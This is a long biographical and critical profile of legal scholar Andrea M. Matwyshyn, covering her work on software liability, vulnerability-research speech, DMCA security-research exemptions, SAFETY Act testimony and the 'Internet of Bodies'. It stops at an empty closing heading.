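# Andrea M. Matwyshyn: legal scholar of computer security, Penn State professor and former FTC adviser

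## Training, law practice and first academic work, 1996 to 2013

Andrea M. Matwyshyn is an American professor of law and engineering policy at Pennsylvania State University who writes on computer security, consumer protection and the legal duties of technology companies. For two decades she has argued that companies should be responsible for the safety of the code they sell or rely on. The dispute over that responsibility now extends to artificial intelligence, and according to her curriculum vitae, her current research covers the intersection of AI, security, governance and legal liability.

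### Flawed software and who pays for it

Information security is the protection of computer systems and data from unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. Specialists divide this aim into three properties: confidentiality (data stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) and availability (people can reach the data when they need to). A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Some vulnerabilities come from bad design, such as weak identity checks, and others from programming errors. Matwyshyn (2013), in *Hacking Speech*, objected to "cybersecurity" as a name for the whole field. She wrote that "cyber" traditionally refers only to the internet, whereas an employee can copy secret files onto a thumb drive without an internet connection.

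In the United States, software makers have seldom had to pay for harm caused by flaws in their products, and the first reason is contract. Users must accept an agreement, usually by clicking, before they can use a product. Matwyshyn (2007), in *Technoconsen(t)sus*, catalogued the usual terms, including use at one's own risk, a disclaimer of warranties and a limit on liability. If a customer sues in tort instead (the law of civil wrongs outside contract), the economic-loss rule generally bars compensation for a purely financial loss when the product has injured nobody and damaged no other property. That leaves the customer with a claim under the contract, in which the maker has already disclaimed liability.

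The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can act where such a lawsuit would fail. It enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, under which consumers themselves cannot sue. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that promises strong data protection but neglects it risks a charge of deception, and the neglect alone may count as unfair. In June 2012, for instance, the commission sued the hotel chain Wyndham over data breaches.

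### From corporate practice to the university

Matwyshyn earned all her degrees at Northwestern University: a bachelor's degree and a master's in international relations in 1996, a law degree in 1999, and a doctorate in human development and social policy in 2005. Her Penn State profile describes the doctoral field as applied developmental psychology. She studied which individual characteristics account for teenagers' interest in technology careers and in starting technology companies. She published part of this research in 2003 as *Silicon Ceilings*, a law review article on the gender gap among information technology professionals.

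Before finishing the doctorate, she practised law from August 1999 to July 2003 in the corporate and securities groups of two Chicago firms, Neal, Gerber and Eisenberg and then Schwartz, Cooper. She worked on mergers, securities regulation, technology transactions and licensing. Two of her early articles dealt with the same subjects, covering what a listed company must tell its investors and the terms a licence can make a customer accept.

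In 2003 Northwestern appointed her a clinical assistant professor. She supervised students who represented technology entrepreneurs, taught the regulation of online commerce and co-taught an information security class in the computer science department. She also discloses a 2004 Microsoft grant to develop a curriculum in "trustworthy computing". According to her official Penn State Dickinson Law biography, *Andrea M. Matwyshyn*, she moved to the University of Florida's law school in 2005 and founded the Center for Information Research there. The centre spanned law, business and engineering. That year she also began teaching a course in information security law, which she describes as one of the first in any law school.

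From 2007 to 2014 she was an assistant professor of legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and from 2013 she also advised the FTC. She became an affiliate of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2012. In its profile of her from the Wharton years, the center listed her subjects as "hackers", both destructive and entrepreneurial, and the effects of "machine-human convergence", especially on children. She later developed her interest in convergence into her work on the Internet of Bodies, her term for human bodies that depend partly on networked technology.

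### Disclosure, consent and a duty of care

In her early articles, Matwyshyn looked for existing legal rules that could make companies take security seriously. In *Material Vulnerabilities*, Matwyshyn (2005) started with securities law, which requires listed companies to tell investors about "material" matters, meaning those important to a reasonable investor. She proposed that these companies disclose how they handle information security. She reasoned that listed companies are the most connected points in the economy, so better habits would spread from them, and that disclosure would show regulators where protection was weak. She had used network theory in a related way a year earlier in *Of Nodes and Power Laws*, an article on internet jurisdiction.

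The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these disclosure duties, issued its first direct guidance on cybersecurity in October 2011. In 2023 it went further and issued rules that, according to Serwin and Curry (2023), require public companies to disclose their cyber risks and incidents. Matwyshyn lists both steps on her curriculum vitae as partly following her recommendations. They do match in part, but this does not establish that she influenced the SEC, because six years of data breaches and new state notification laws came between her article and the 2011 guidance.

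Her case for disclosure rests on a low opinion of "security through obscurity", the practice of keeping flaws secret in the hope that attackers will not find them. She called the strategy widely discredited and cited the law professor Peter Swire in support. But Swire, summarizing his own research, wrote that secrecy often helps security and often hurts it, and he built a model to explain when it does each. The distinction matters for *Material Vulnerabilities* because an account of how a company manages its risks gives an attacker little help, while a description of an unrepaired flaw might provide a way in.

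In *Technoconsen(t)sus* she turned to the customer's side. Her example was digital rights management, the code that record companies and others add to their products to prevent copying. Some Sony BMG music discs installed a rootkit, a program that hides itself on a computer, and it created a security hole that hackers could use to take control of the machine. The user agreement called it "a small proprietary software program". Installing hidden code on someone else's computer looks like criminal intrusion unless the owner has consented, so the legality of the practice depended on the user's click to accept the agreement.

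She found that courts asked only whether a company had displayed its terms conspicuously. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced terms that appeared on screen every time the program ran. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2001), a court refused to enforce terms behind a small link at the bottom of a page. Neither approach shows whether anyone understood the terms or whether they were fair. She thought judges should use the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain, to examine both the substance of an agreement and its presentation.

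Her remedy was a "reasonable digital consumer" standard based on experiment. A company would test its agreement on a sample of real consumers, much as software firms already test their screens and menus. The test would check whether people could find the agreement, whether they saw it before the code installed itself, and whether they understood that the code might expose their machine to attack. If the agreement came before a court, the judge would check whether the test was sound instead of imagining a typical consumer. If the company had run no test, a court-appointed expert would run one. She took the model from trademark cases, in which the parties use surveys to prove or disprove that shoppers confuse two brands. A company whose agreement failed would keep its ordinary copyright and lose only the extra rights it had claimed by contract. She also drew on her other training, borrowing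 from the developmental psychologists Urie Bronfenbrenner and Lev Vygotsky and writing of a legal structure that "scaffolds" users as a teacher supports a pupil.

Such a test would very probably have caught the Sony clause. It would do less for a customer who understands the terms but accepts them because every rival product has the same ones. Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, argue more broadly that powerful companies can nudge and manipulate consumers against their own interests, and propose consumer trust as an alternative to relying so heavily on consent.

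By 2010 Matwyshyn was arguing for duties that would not depend on a contract. In *Hidden Engines of Destruction* she defended a "reasonable expectation of code safety" and a common-law duty to warn of dangerous flaws and repair them, which judges could recognise without new legislation. In *Corporate Cyborgs and Technology Risks*, Matwyshyn (2010) compared companies that depend on technology they manage badly to the brokerage firms of the 1960s and 1970s, whose record-keeping failures forced the SEC to intervene. She called for a regime of information accountability.

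She had meanwhile edited and contributed to *Harboring Data* (2009), a Stanford University Press volume on corporate information security. In September 2009 a law firm wrote to her on behalf of the job site Monster.com. She later cited the letter in a footnote as evidence that even legal academics and academic presses receive legal correspondence when they publicise a company's history of security flaws. She does not name the publication at issue, but the date and the mention of a press fit *Harboring Data*.

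### Hacking Speech

Security researchers had faced such pressure for years. *Ethics in Security Vulnerability Research* (2010), which Matwyshyn wrote with the computer scientists Salvatore Stolfo, Angelos Keromytis and Ang Cui, called for a code of conduct for people who look for security flaws. In *Hacking Speech* (2013), she asked what protection the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech gives them.

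The article opens with Barnaby Jack, a researcher who in July 2010 made a cash machine dispense fake money in front of an audience at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that Matwyshyn attends every year. She classes Jack's talk as "vulnerability speech" because it identified a dangerous flaw and a criminal could in principle have used it. The Supreme Court had never decided how far the Constitution protects factual speech of this sort, and lower courts had reached different results. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of manuals that a contract killer had followed. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), another court shielded a magazine whose description of a dangerous sexual practice, printed with clear warnings, had preceded a reader's death. Judges also disagreed about when to treat computer code as expression and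 when to treat it as a device.

Matwyshyn proposed to treat code like any other speech and to look at the speaker's conduct. Her "repurposed speech scale" has four factors.

| Factor | Counts towards protection | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Better security | Exploiting the flaw |
| Forum | Reputable public conference or publication | Private forum with a high risk of crime, or private sale to someone other than the code's author |
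| Scarcity of the knowledge | An expert reveals an unknown flaw | A novice repeats known ones |
| Risk mitigation | Warning the code's author, delaying publication, limiting what the demonstration code can do | Releasing attack code without notice |

A court would weigh the four factors together and protect the speech if the result fell in the middle. Jack would pass easily because he wanted safer machines, spoke at leading conferences and had rare expertise, and because he and his employer had delayed the talk for a year while the manufacturer repaired the flaw. The security firm IOActive also did well on mitigation, because it withheld the companies' names when it described flaws in "smart" electricity equipment in 2009.

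In Matwyshyn's analysis, private sales of exploits have the weakest claim to constitutional protection. She reported that governments and middlemen paid up to $200,000 for a single "zero-day exploit", code that attacks a flaw with no fix yet. The French firm Vupen broke Google's Chrome browser in 2012, and its chief executive said he would not share the method with Google for even $1 million, because the firm wanted to keep it for its customers. She argued that speech of this kind is no longer part of public debate and begins to resemble a product, and that the state may regulate dangerous products. In her view, a narrow ban on selling exploits to foreign governments that threaten US security would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge, but a ban on all disclosure of vulnerabilities should not. She also rejected a statute protecting every security researcher, because researchers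 themselves cannot agree on who counts as one or what conduct is reasonable.

Earlier tests by two other law professors suggest the most serious objection to Matwyshyn's. Martin Redish, on whose work she built, would withdraw protection only if several conditions all held. One concerns how far the public already has the information, since suppressing what everyone can find achieves little. Matwyshyn reversed this factor, so that common knowledge counts against the speaker and expert knowledge counts in the speaker's favour, because she thought rare expertise adds most to public debate. But this gives experts more constitutional protection than amateurs and requires judges to grade the worth of what people say. Redish called that strategy "highly risky" and would let a court consider value only as a reason to protect speech, never to punish it. Eugene Volokh's rule is easier to apply in advance.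 He would protect speech that helps criminals unless the speaker tells a few people he knows are likely offenders, the speech has almost no lawful use, or the possible harm is on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

Matwyshyn answers with a presumption in favour of speech when the score is mixed, which meets part of the objection. A hobbyist who lists known flaws at a public conference, hoping to improve security but warning nobody, would score two against two and be protected. The presumption can also protect more than she seems to want. In 2012 a team of researchers published ready-made attack code for industrial controllers of a kind used in power and water plants, without first alerting the manufacturers, whom they accused of ignoring known problems. She marked the team down on mitigation. But she deliberately takes speakers at their word on the stated goal factor, and these were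 experts speaking publicly, so a simple count might well favour them. She assigns no weights to the four factors, so a researcher cannot tell beforehand how much a failure to warn would count against them.

She expected prosecutors to force the issue, and pointed to Andrew Auernheimer, who was convicted in November 2012. He had collected the details of more than 100,000 AT&T customers through a hole in the company's website and, by her account, went to the press without telling AT&T. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because the government had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not settle the question of speech. In a footnote in *Hacking Speech*, she also wanted Congress and the courts to re-examine the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing digital locks. She wrote that the harm lies in unauthorised use of the code behind the lock, not in bypassing the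 lock.

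## Federal service, Princeton and Northeastern, 2013 to 2018

On 18 November 2013, FTC chair Edith Ramirez named Matwyshyn a senior policy adviser on privacy and data security, to join the agency's Office of Policy Planning in December. Matwyshyn describes the job in her curriculum vitae as advising commissioners and career staff, both in that office and in the Bureau of Consumer Protection. She also built the agency's relationship with the DEF CON conference and co-led a team of lawyers who ran a public innovation contest.

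She spent the next academic year at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where she taught internet law, organised a conference on physical harm from security failures and held the Microsoft visiting professorship from January to June 2015. She remained a research collaborator there until 2017. Northeastern University in Boston made her a full professor of law in 2015, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. She co-founded Northeastern's Center for Law, Innovation and Creativity and ran hackathons on technology policy. She was also a US-UK Fulbright cyber security scholar in 2016-17 and a senior fellow of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, from 2017 to 2019.

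### The right to test a device one owns

While at the FTC she continued the defence of security researchers she had begun in *Hacking Speech*. She told Risk & Compliance Journal, in an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Cyber Cavalry Rides to the Rescue of Internet of Things*, that some companies treat a report of a flaw as an attack on the product and find it cheaper to silence the researcher by legal means. She also helped write a public petition to change the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Dark Reading's *White Hat Hackers Fight for Legal Reform* quotes her as expecting a long process and pointing to the DMCA's exemption procedure as one way forward.

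*Make DMCA About Copyright Again*, a post on the disclose.io blog, distinguishes the anti-hacking statute, which concerns "other people's computers", from the DMCA, which matters for "my computer" and the software on it. Copyright covers software, and manufacturers often protect theirs with encryption or another digital lock. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing such a lock, even if the person copies nothing afterwards. Someone who buys a car and wants to check its code for dangerous flaws may therefore break copyright law just by unlocking it.

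Congress included a few exceptions, such as one for encryption research, but these left much uncertain. In *CYBER!*, Matwyshyn (2018) blamed the statute's term for a lock, "technological measure", which sounds technical to lawyers but has no settled meaning in computer science. For example, if a device had no port for extracting its code, researchers could not tell whether the missing port counted as a lock. Companies exploited this uncertainty to threaten people who found embarrassing flaws. Leading academics reported that researchers could often examine less than 40% of the code they had hoped to study.

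Congress had built a remedy into the law. Every three years the Copyright Office invites petitions for exemptions, sorts them into classes, takes comments and holds hearings. The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lasts only until the next round and covers only the act of bypassing a lock, so selling or distributing tools for that purpose remains illegal.

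The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* set a deadline of 3 November 2014 for the round that ended in 2015. Matwyshyn represented five computer scientists: Steven Bellovin of Columbia, Matt Blaze of Pennsylvania, Edward Felten of Princeton, Alex Halderman of Michigan and Nadia Heninger of Pennsylvania. Their *Petition for Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) asked for permission to bypass locks for good-faith testing of software and databases whose flaws might endanger the public, regardless of the kind of device. The cryptographer Matthew Green filed a parallel request in the same class, and other petitioners sought separate exemptions for vehicles and networked medical devices.

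Carmakers and medical device manufacturers, among them General Motors and the trade association AdvaMed, opposed these proposals. They argued that the statute's existing exceptions were enough and that published flaws could put drivers and patients at risk. The two sides also disagreed about whether researchers should have to warn the manufacturer before publishing. Matwyshyn continued to argue for the proposals after the hearings. On 29 June, Matwyshyn, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) wrote to the Copyright Office in a letter also signed by Mark Stanislav of the security firm Rapid7.

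In October 2015 the Librarian granted part of what they wanted. The exemption covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and implanted medical devices with their monitoring systems. It came with conditions:

- The researcher had to acquire the device lawfully and break no other law, including the anti-hacking statute.
- The work had to take place in a controlled setting designed to avoid harm, and a medical device could not be one that patients used or would use.
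- The findings had to serve mainly to improve security or safety, and could not help anyone infringe copyright.
- Except for voting machines, testing could begin only after 12 months, which gave other federal agencies time to prepare.

The rule did not require researchers to warn manufacturers first. Matwyshyn's curriculum vitae describes it as permission to test "all consumer devices, including election systems and medical devices", but this overstates its scope, because hospital equipment outside the implant category did not qualify. The condition that researchers comply with other laws was a more serious limit. A researcher who misjudged the vague anti-hacking statute could also lose the copyright exemption and face claims under both laws.

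The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2016), a digital rights group, welcomed the exemption but called it a temporary fix. When the next round opened, Felten and Halderman sought renewal and objected to the limits on good-faith work. CDT (2018) supported a wider exemption, citing Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who had found flaws in a Jeep's entertainment system that would let an attacker turn off the engine.

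The 2018 rule removed the list of eligible devices and the word "controlled", and it allowed tests on computers and networks with the owner's permission. Under the 2021 rule, breaking another law no longer forfeits the exemption, though the researcher can still face liability under that law. The Librarian renewed the exemption on these terms in October 2024. It still requires lawful acquisition or the owner's permission, precautions against harm and a genuine security purpose.

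In the same 2024 round, the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for people who study generative AI systems for bias and other harmful output. The Register accepted that the research was valuable but found that Section 1201 was not preventing it. AI companies run their models on their own servers and can suspend or restrict a researcher's account under their terms of service. A copyright exemption would not stop them. The security exemption covers computer programs in general, so it should still protect someone who looks for security flaws in AI software on a lawfully acquired machine.

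### The SAFETY Act hearing

On 28 July 2015, while the Copyright Office was considering the petition, Matwyshyn testified before a House Homeland Security subcommittee about the SAFETY Act, which Congress had passed in 2002 so that fear of lawsuits would not discourage companies from developing anti-terrorism products. The hearing transcript, *Promoting and Incentivizing Cybersecurity Best Practices* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2016), explains how the law works. A company submits its product to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If DHS "designates" the product, the maker's liability after a terrorist attack is capped at an agreed amount of insurance, and courts cannot award punitive damages. "Certification" adds a presumption that courts will dismiss the claims unless the company obtained its approval by fraud or wilful misconduct. These protections, which also cover customers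 who use an approved product, take effect only when the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an act of terrorism.

The committee was considering whether a serious "cyber incident" should have the same effect. The other two witnesses, both lawyers with clients in the programme, supported the change. Brian Finch of George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security argued that the act already covered computer attacks and that DHS had approved several security products. He said an amendment would make this clear and spare the secretary from using the word "terrorism". Raymond Biagini of the law firm Covington and Burling, who had drafted the certification provision in 2002, wanted protection to depend on how much damage an attack did. He said that terrorists usually claim responsibility while computer attackers hide, so a test based on the attacker's identity makes little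 sense.

Matwyshyn opposed any such legal protection for security products. She said the market needed no stimulus because worldwide sales were near $80 billion that year and expected to reach $93 billion within two years. She worried most about who would choose the products. A company's engineers would pick whatever worked best against current attacks, but its finance chief or general counsel might prefer an older product that came with legal protection. She cited Shellshock, a flaw in widely used software that companies rushed to fix in 2014. A product certified before such a discovery could keep its legal protection long after it stopped being safe.

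She also thought makers with less to fear from lawsuits would be slower to repair their products. DHS could not force them to make repairs. In one official warning, the department had complained that Festo, a maker of industrial controls, had decided not to fix flaws in one of its products, "placing critical infrastructure asset owners using this product at risk".

Finch and Biagini answered that approval was not a one-off. Applicants had to show a programme of quality control, and companies had to report material changes to their products. This answers part of the objection but leaves open how closely DHS examined the code. Matwyshyn had found no sign in the department's published material that it tested the products by attacking them itself, and neither man said that it did. Her claim that the cost of lawyers would shut out start-ups was weaker. Applying was free, and Representative James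 Langevin cited figures showing that small businesses had received 22 of the 60 approvals in 2013.

Her statements on liability were also in tension. She warned that the amendment would remove an important reason to repair software, but she told Langevin that "the liability doesn't exist yet" because courts had not developed the law. If few lawsuits against companies succeeded, protection from them would change little. Her position makes more sense as a claim about future liability. She wanted state courts and legislatures to experiment with liability before Congress limited it, and early federal protection would have prevented this for the products it covered.

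Finch said that no secretary had ever declared an act of terrorism under the law. The shield would therefore have mattered only after a catastrophe, and a company that neglected routine repairs could still have faced ordinary lawsuits. That makes her prediction about slow repairs less likely. It does not affect her prediction about buyers, which Finch supported when he said that DHS's review alone, without any declaration, was "extremely helpful" to the executives who choose security products.

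She proposed instead to spend the programme's money on tax incentives for small businesses that trained staff, hired security specialists or bought security products. The incentives would phase out over ten years. In the previous Congress, the House had passed a clarifying amendment like the one Finch wanted, but the final bill omitted it.

### Reciprocal security

In *CYBER!* she extended this criticism to US security policy as a whole. The article, published in March 2018 in the 2017 volume of the BYU Law Review, takes most of its section headings from internet memes. Its argument rests on what Matwyshyn calls "reciprocal security vulnerability". Government and business run much of the same software and hold each other's data, so a weakness in either can expose both.

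Her examples run in both directions. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, disclosed breaches that exposed more than 21 million records, and it blamed a private contractor. Ten years earlier, the record company Sony BMG had created a national security problem with the hidden program that she had discussed in *Technoconsen(t)sus*. Employees installed the program when they played the company's music discs on their work computers. It reached networks at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and one researcher estimated that it reached more than 500,000 networks in total.

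She thought two ideas dominated policy and that neither dealt with this dependence. One was information sharing, the basis of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats. She objected that companies with the worst security have the most reason to stay silent. Those that do report lack common standards for describing and ranking flaws, so their reports are hard to combine. Even the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, was struggling with the volume. She thought sharing could help, but only after someone had built a system to make the information usable.

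The other idea was deterrence, the hope that the threat of punishment will discourage attackers. Investigators often cannot establish who carried out an attack, and many suspects live in countries that will not extradite them. A small group with the right exploit can do damage that once required an army. She cited the attack of late 2009 on Google and about twenty other companies, which linked the intruders to the Chinese government. The intruders apparently wanted to learn which Chinese agents US investigators had identified, and the threat of prosecution would hardly have deterred them. She conceded that deterrence may work in part against domestic attackers.

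Some scholars concerned with deterrence had also proposed broad bans on selling exploits. Matwyshyn had accepted in *Hacking Speech* that a narrow ban on sales to hostile governments could be constitutional, but here she stressed that buyers include companies repairing their own products. Facebook had paid more than $5 million in "bug bounties", rewards for reporting flaws. A US ban would also miss the many sellers who are not American.

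She traced these policies to three mistakes. One was "Internet exceptionalism", which treats security as purely an online matter. This is the habit behind the word "cybersecurity" that she had already criticised in *Hacking Speech*. Another was "incommensurability", her term for lawyers and engineers using the same words differently, as with the DMCA's "technological measure". She saw a similar gap between agencies. The FTC consulted outside experts and encouraged encryption, while the Justice Department concentrated on prosecution and appeared to disagree about encryption. She viewed the FTC favourably, including its scholar-in-residence programme, in which she had served.

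The mistake she examined at greatest length was "privacy conflation", the treatment of security as a branch of privacy law. In her account, privacy concerns what a person reasonably expects a company to do with information about them, while security concerns whether a system can withstand an outsider's attack on its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hydroelectric plant whose controls anyone can reach over the internet has a grave security problem even if it holds no personal data. She was answering the law professor Derek Bambauer, who had written that security carries out choices made about privacy and that policy should concentrate on limiting the damage from breaches.

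The power plant example shows convincingly that the two fields differ. Her further claim, that security is "always objectively testable", is harder to accept. She defines a secure system as one that can defend itself against all possible outside attackers, and probably no useful system can. Testing can prove that a flaw exists, but not that none remains. The legal question is then, as she says herself, whether the company should have foreseen the failure, and that requires a judgement about reasonable care and cost. Another law professor, Nathan Sales, had argued that the best number of intrusions is not zero, because prevention also costs money. Matwyshyn replied that no pacemaker patient would agree. Her answer is strong for pacemakers but weaker for an online shop, although she adds that attackers can take over even trivial devices and use them against hospitals.

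Her alternative, "reciprocal security", applies the same approach to government and business. One part, which she calls a security vigilance infrastructure, consists of common methods for auditing systems and for reporting, indexing and scoring flaws. The other, "defense primacy", would have regulators act against companies and public bodies with obviously poor security before an attack, instead of waiting to prosecute the attacker afterwards. She wanted policymakers to learn to think like an adversary, and used the Monty Hall problem to show how. In the problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a game-show host who knows which door hides a car opens one of the others to reveal a goat. The contestant does better to switch doors because the host's choice reveals information.

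Her first proposals were for Congress to create an office of technical advisers on information technology, modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment that it had stopped funding in 1995, and to make the 2015 research exemption permanent. She also wanted Congress to clarify the anti-hacking statute and set up a hotline and an ombudsman for government employees and contractors whose superiors ignored security problems. *Cyber Harder* (Matwyshyn, 2018), the companion essay in which she had promised to develop the proposals, opened with the NotPetya attack. In 2017 this malicious software struck businesses in more than 20 countries, including shipping companies and law firms, and caused an estimated $1.2 billion in damage.

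## The Internet of Bodies: the argument and its reception

In June 2016, while she was at Northeastern, Matwyshyn presented a paper, "The Internet of Bodies", at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. *Bodies in the Clouds*, by the journalist Wendy Grossman, describes the idea as new and places its introduction at that meeting, but the phrase was older. A speaker had applied it to wearable clothing in 2013, and the technology site Motherboard had used it in a headline about hacking in 2014. Matwyshyn lists both uses in a footnote and says only that she first defined the term for law and policy. *The next generation of the ‘Internet of Bodies’*, a press article reposted by Stanford CIS, therefore goes too far in saying she coined it. Other scholars soon took up the phrase, including Pauwels and Denton (2018) in *The Internet of Bodies*, a law review article on "life and death in the age of AI".

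In *The ‘Internet of Bodies’ Is Here. Are Courts and Regulators Ready?*, Matwyshyn (2018) asked Wall Street Journal readers who controls a device in someone's body, who may use its data and who must make sure it works. She gave her full answer in October 2019, after she had moved to Penn State. In *The Internet of Bodies*, Matwyshyn (2019) defined her subject as a network of human bodies whose integrity and functioning depend at least partly on the internet and related technologies, such as artificial intelligence. She applied the three properties of information security to the human body. If an attacker alters a pacemaker's code, the patient's body loses integrity, and if the pacemaker shuts down, part of the body is no longer available.

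Matwyshyn sorts the devices into three generations:

- **Body external.** These devices stay outside the body. One example is a headband that reads brain activity through the scalp, which some schools have used to check whether pupils are paying attention.
- **Body internal.** Part of the device sits inside the body or breaks the skin. The "digital pill", which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in November 2017, signals from the stomach that the patient has taken the medicine.
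- **Body melded.** These devices join the mind to outside computers, reading signals from the brain and sending others back. Her main example is the implant planned by Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

In 2019 she reported estimates that melded devices might be only a decade away. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, but that device only reads signals, letting a paralysed user move a cursor.

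The definition fits some of these devices much better than others. A person with a pacemaker depends on its code, but if a fitness band fails, its wearer loses only a step count. She also includes coats and boots with sewn-in sensors, and suits that collect body heat to mine cryptocurrency. These raise questions about privacy and dignity, but the wearer's organs don't rely on them.

### Four inherited faults

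Matwyshyn expected the mistakes of the Internet of Things (household and industrial products that connect to the internet) to recur in body-connected devices. She gave four of these mistakes comic names.

The "Better with Bacon" problem is needless connectivity. Some manufacturers add internet access to products the way some restaurants add bacon to everything, although each connection gives an attacker another way in. In 2013 security researchers warned that criminals would use connected gadgets to flood websites with traffic. Three years later, many hijacked devices did this to Twitter and Reddit.

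In the "Magic Gadget" problem, people trust a device so much that they make no plan for its failure. In March 2016 ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays, disrupted a Maryland chain of 10 hospitals and 250 clinics. The chain had reportedly left flaws unfixed that specialists had known about since 2007. Matwyshyn asks the reader to imagine the same attack on the devices inside the patients.

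She calls shipping a product without securing it "Builder Bias", and her main example is a pacemaker. In August 2017 the FDA told patients to visit their doctors for a software update, in what she describes as its first recall solely over information security. The manufacturer had at first denied the flaw and sued the researchers who found it. She leaves out that the researchers, at a firm called MedSec, had taken their findings to an investment firm that was betting on a fall in the manufacturer's share price, and had not warned the manufacturer first. They would have scored badly on risk mitigation under her own test in *Hacking Speech*.

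The last fault, "Mandatory Soup", is named after the guest at a set-menu wedding dinner who cannot refuse the soup. Connected products crowd out simpler ones, and their licences let the maker change or end the service. In 2016 Google-owned Nest shut down the service behind Revolv, a hub for controlling household devices, leaving customers with useless hardware. Matwyshyn calls this "obsolescence through adhesion", after "contracts of adhesion", the legal term for take-it-or-leave-it contracts. If the product were a lens injected into the eye, its owner could pay for surgery to remove it, buy an upgrade or keep a lens that no longer received security updates. Dick Cheney, then US vice president, had his doctor disable the wireless function of his heart implant in 2007, but few patients have the information or bargaining power to ask for that.

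### Why injury should change the law

Her central prediction was that device cases would produce "some forms of" corporate software liability, because judges have compensated bodily injury for centuries and know how to value it. Earlier plaintiffs, who had lost data to a breach, often could not show a court a measurable financial loss. She expected state courts to disagree for years, which she thought better than a rule that protected every product containing software or one that made every maker pay.

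Matwyshyn wanted regulation as well as lawsuits. She asked the FDA to make manufacturers disclose outside tests of their code, the software libraries they had built in and the hardware they had bought from others, and to publish the results in searchable form. A device cleared through the agency's streamlined route because it was similar to an earlier product would have to be as secure as that product. Security researchers would get a formal channel for reporting dangerous flaws. After an accident, the patient or their family could have an independent expert examine the code, and the manufacturer could not use copyright or contract to stop them.

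The FDA does not regulate low-risk "general wellness" products as medical devices, which leaves much of the supervision of fitness trackers to the FTC. Matwyshyn pointed out that in 2018 the FDA had 17,468 staff and the FTC had 1,114. She proposed a joint team drawn from both agencies and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. She also wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to treat body data as credit information when lenders used it. Slow home internet concerned her too, because an urgent software fix might be too large to reach a patient who had bought a cheap service.

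### Who answers for an artificial pancreas

These areas of law can apply together to one patient, such as someone who uses an artificial pancreas. In this device, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, software calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. The FDA approved the first one, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016.

If the code fails and the patient receives the wrong dose, the injury is physical, so the economic-loss rule does not block a claim. The patient may still lose, because federal device law overrides some state lawsuits. Matwyshyn recognised this obstacle and described the courts as divided, but she did not discuss *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court's most important decision on it. The court held that federal law bars most state claims about the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's full premarket review. The patient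 can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement that state law also enforces. The 670G, which she uses as a leading example, passed that review, so it is one of the hardest devices to sue over.

Newer systems have often reached the market through a less demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which she does cite, the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through the streamlined process. She saw that companies can therefore choose between earlier sales and stronger protection from lawsuits. Devices can injure patients even without an attacker. In 2024 a phone app for Tandem's insulin pump kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

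Even if the pump works, its maker may change the licence. Under the sales law of most states, buyers of goods usually get an implied promise that the goods are fit for use. Software licences usually disclaim this promise, and a connected pump is both goods and software. In 2017 the speaker company Sonos told customers that their devices might stop working if they refused a new privacy policy. Customers can do without a speaker, but patients depend on an insulin pump, so the same threat from its maker would be close to duress. Courts can already set aside a contract on that ground. Matwyshyn wanted judges to use duress and unconscionability more readily, and states to add warranties of security and privacy that no licence could remove.

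A third company might also claim that the pancreas infringes its patent. If it won, a court could order the maker to switch off the disputed function while the device was still attached to patients. She suggested compulsory licences, under which the maker would pay the patent owner and keep the device running. Her precedent was a 1990s law in which Congress limited the damages that patent owners could collect from doctors for performing a patented medical procedure, after one patent owner sued a surgeon. On copyright, she relied on the security research exemption that she had helped win.

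Her proposals are weakest if the maker goes bankrupt, because they mostly concern data and wouldn't make anyone maintain the device's code. A bankrupt device company's patient records may be its most valuable asset, and insurers might want to buy them. Matwyshyn would stop lenders from claiming raw body data as security, and would give each patient an automatic legal interest in their own records. A buyer would need the patient's renewed consent, and a patient who refused could have the data deleted. Second Sight, the maker of a retinal implant, nearly went out of business in 2020 and stopped supporting the device, which more than 350 people had in their eyes. Those patients needed someone to have a duty to keep the implants working, or money set aside in advance to pay for it.

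### Heautonomy

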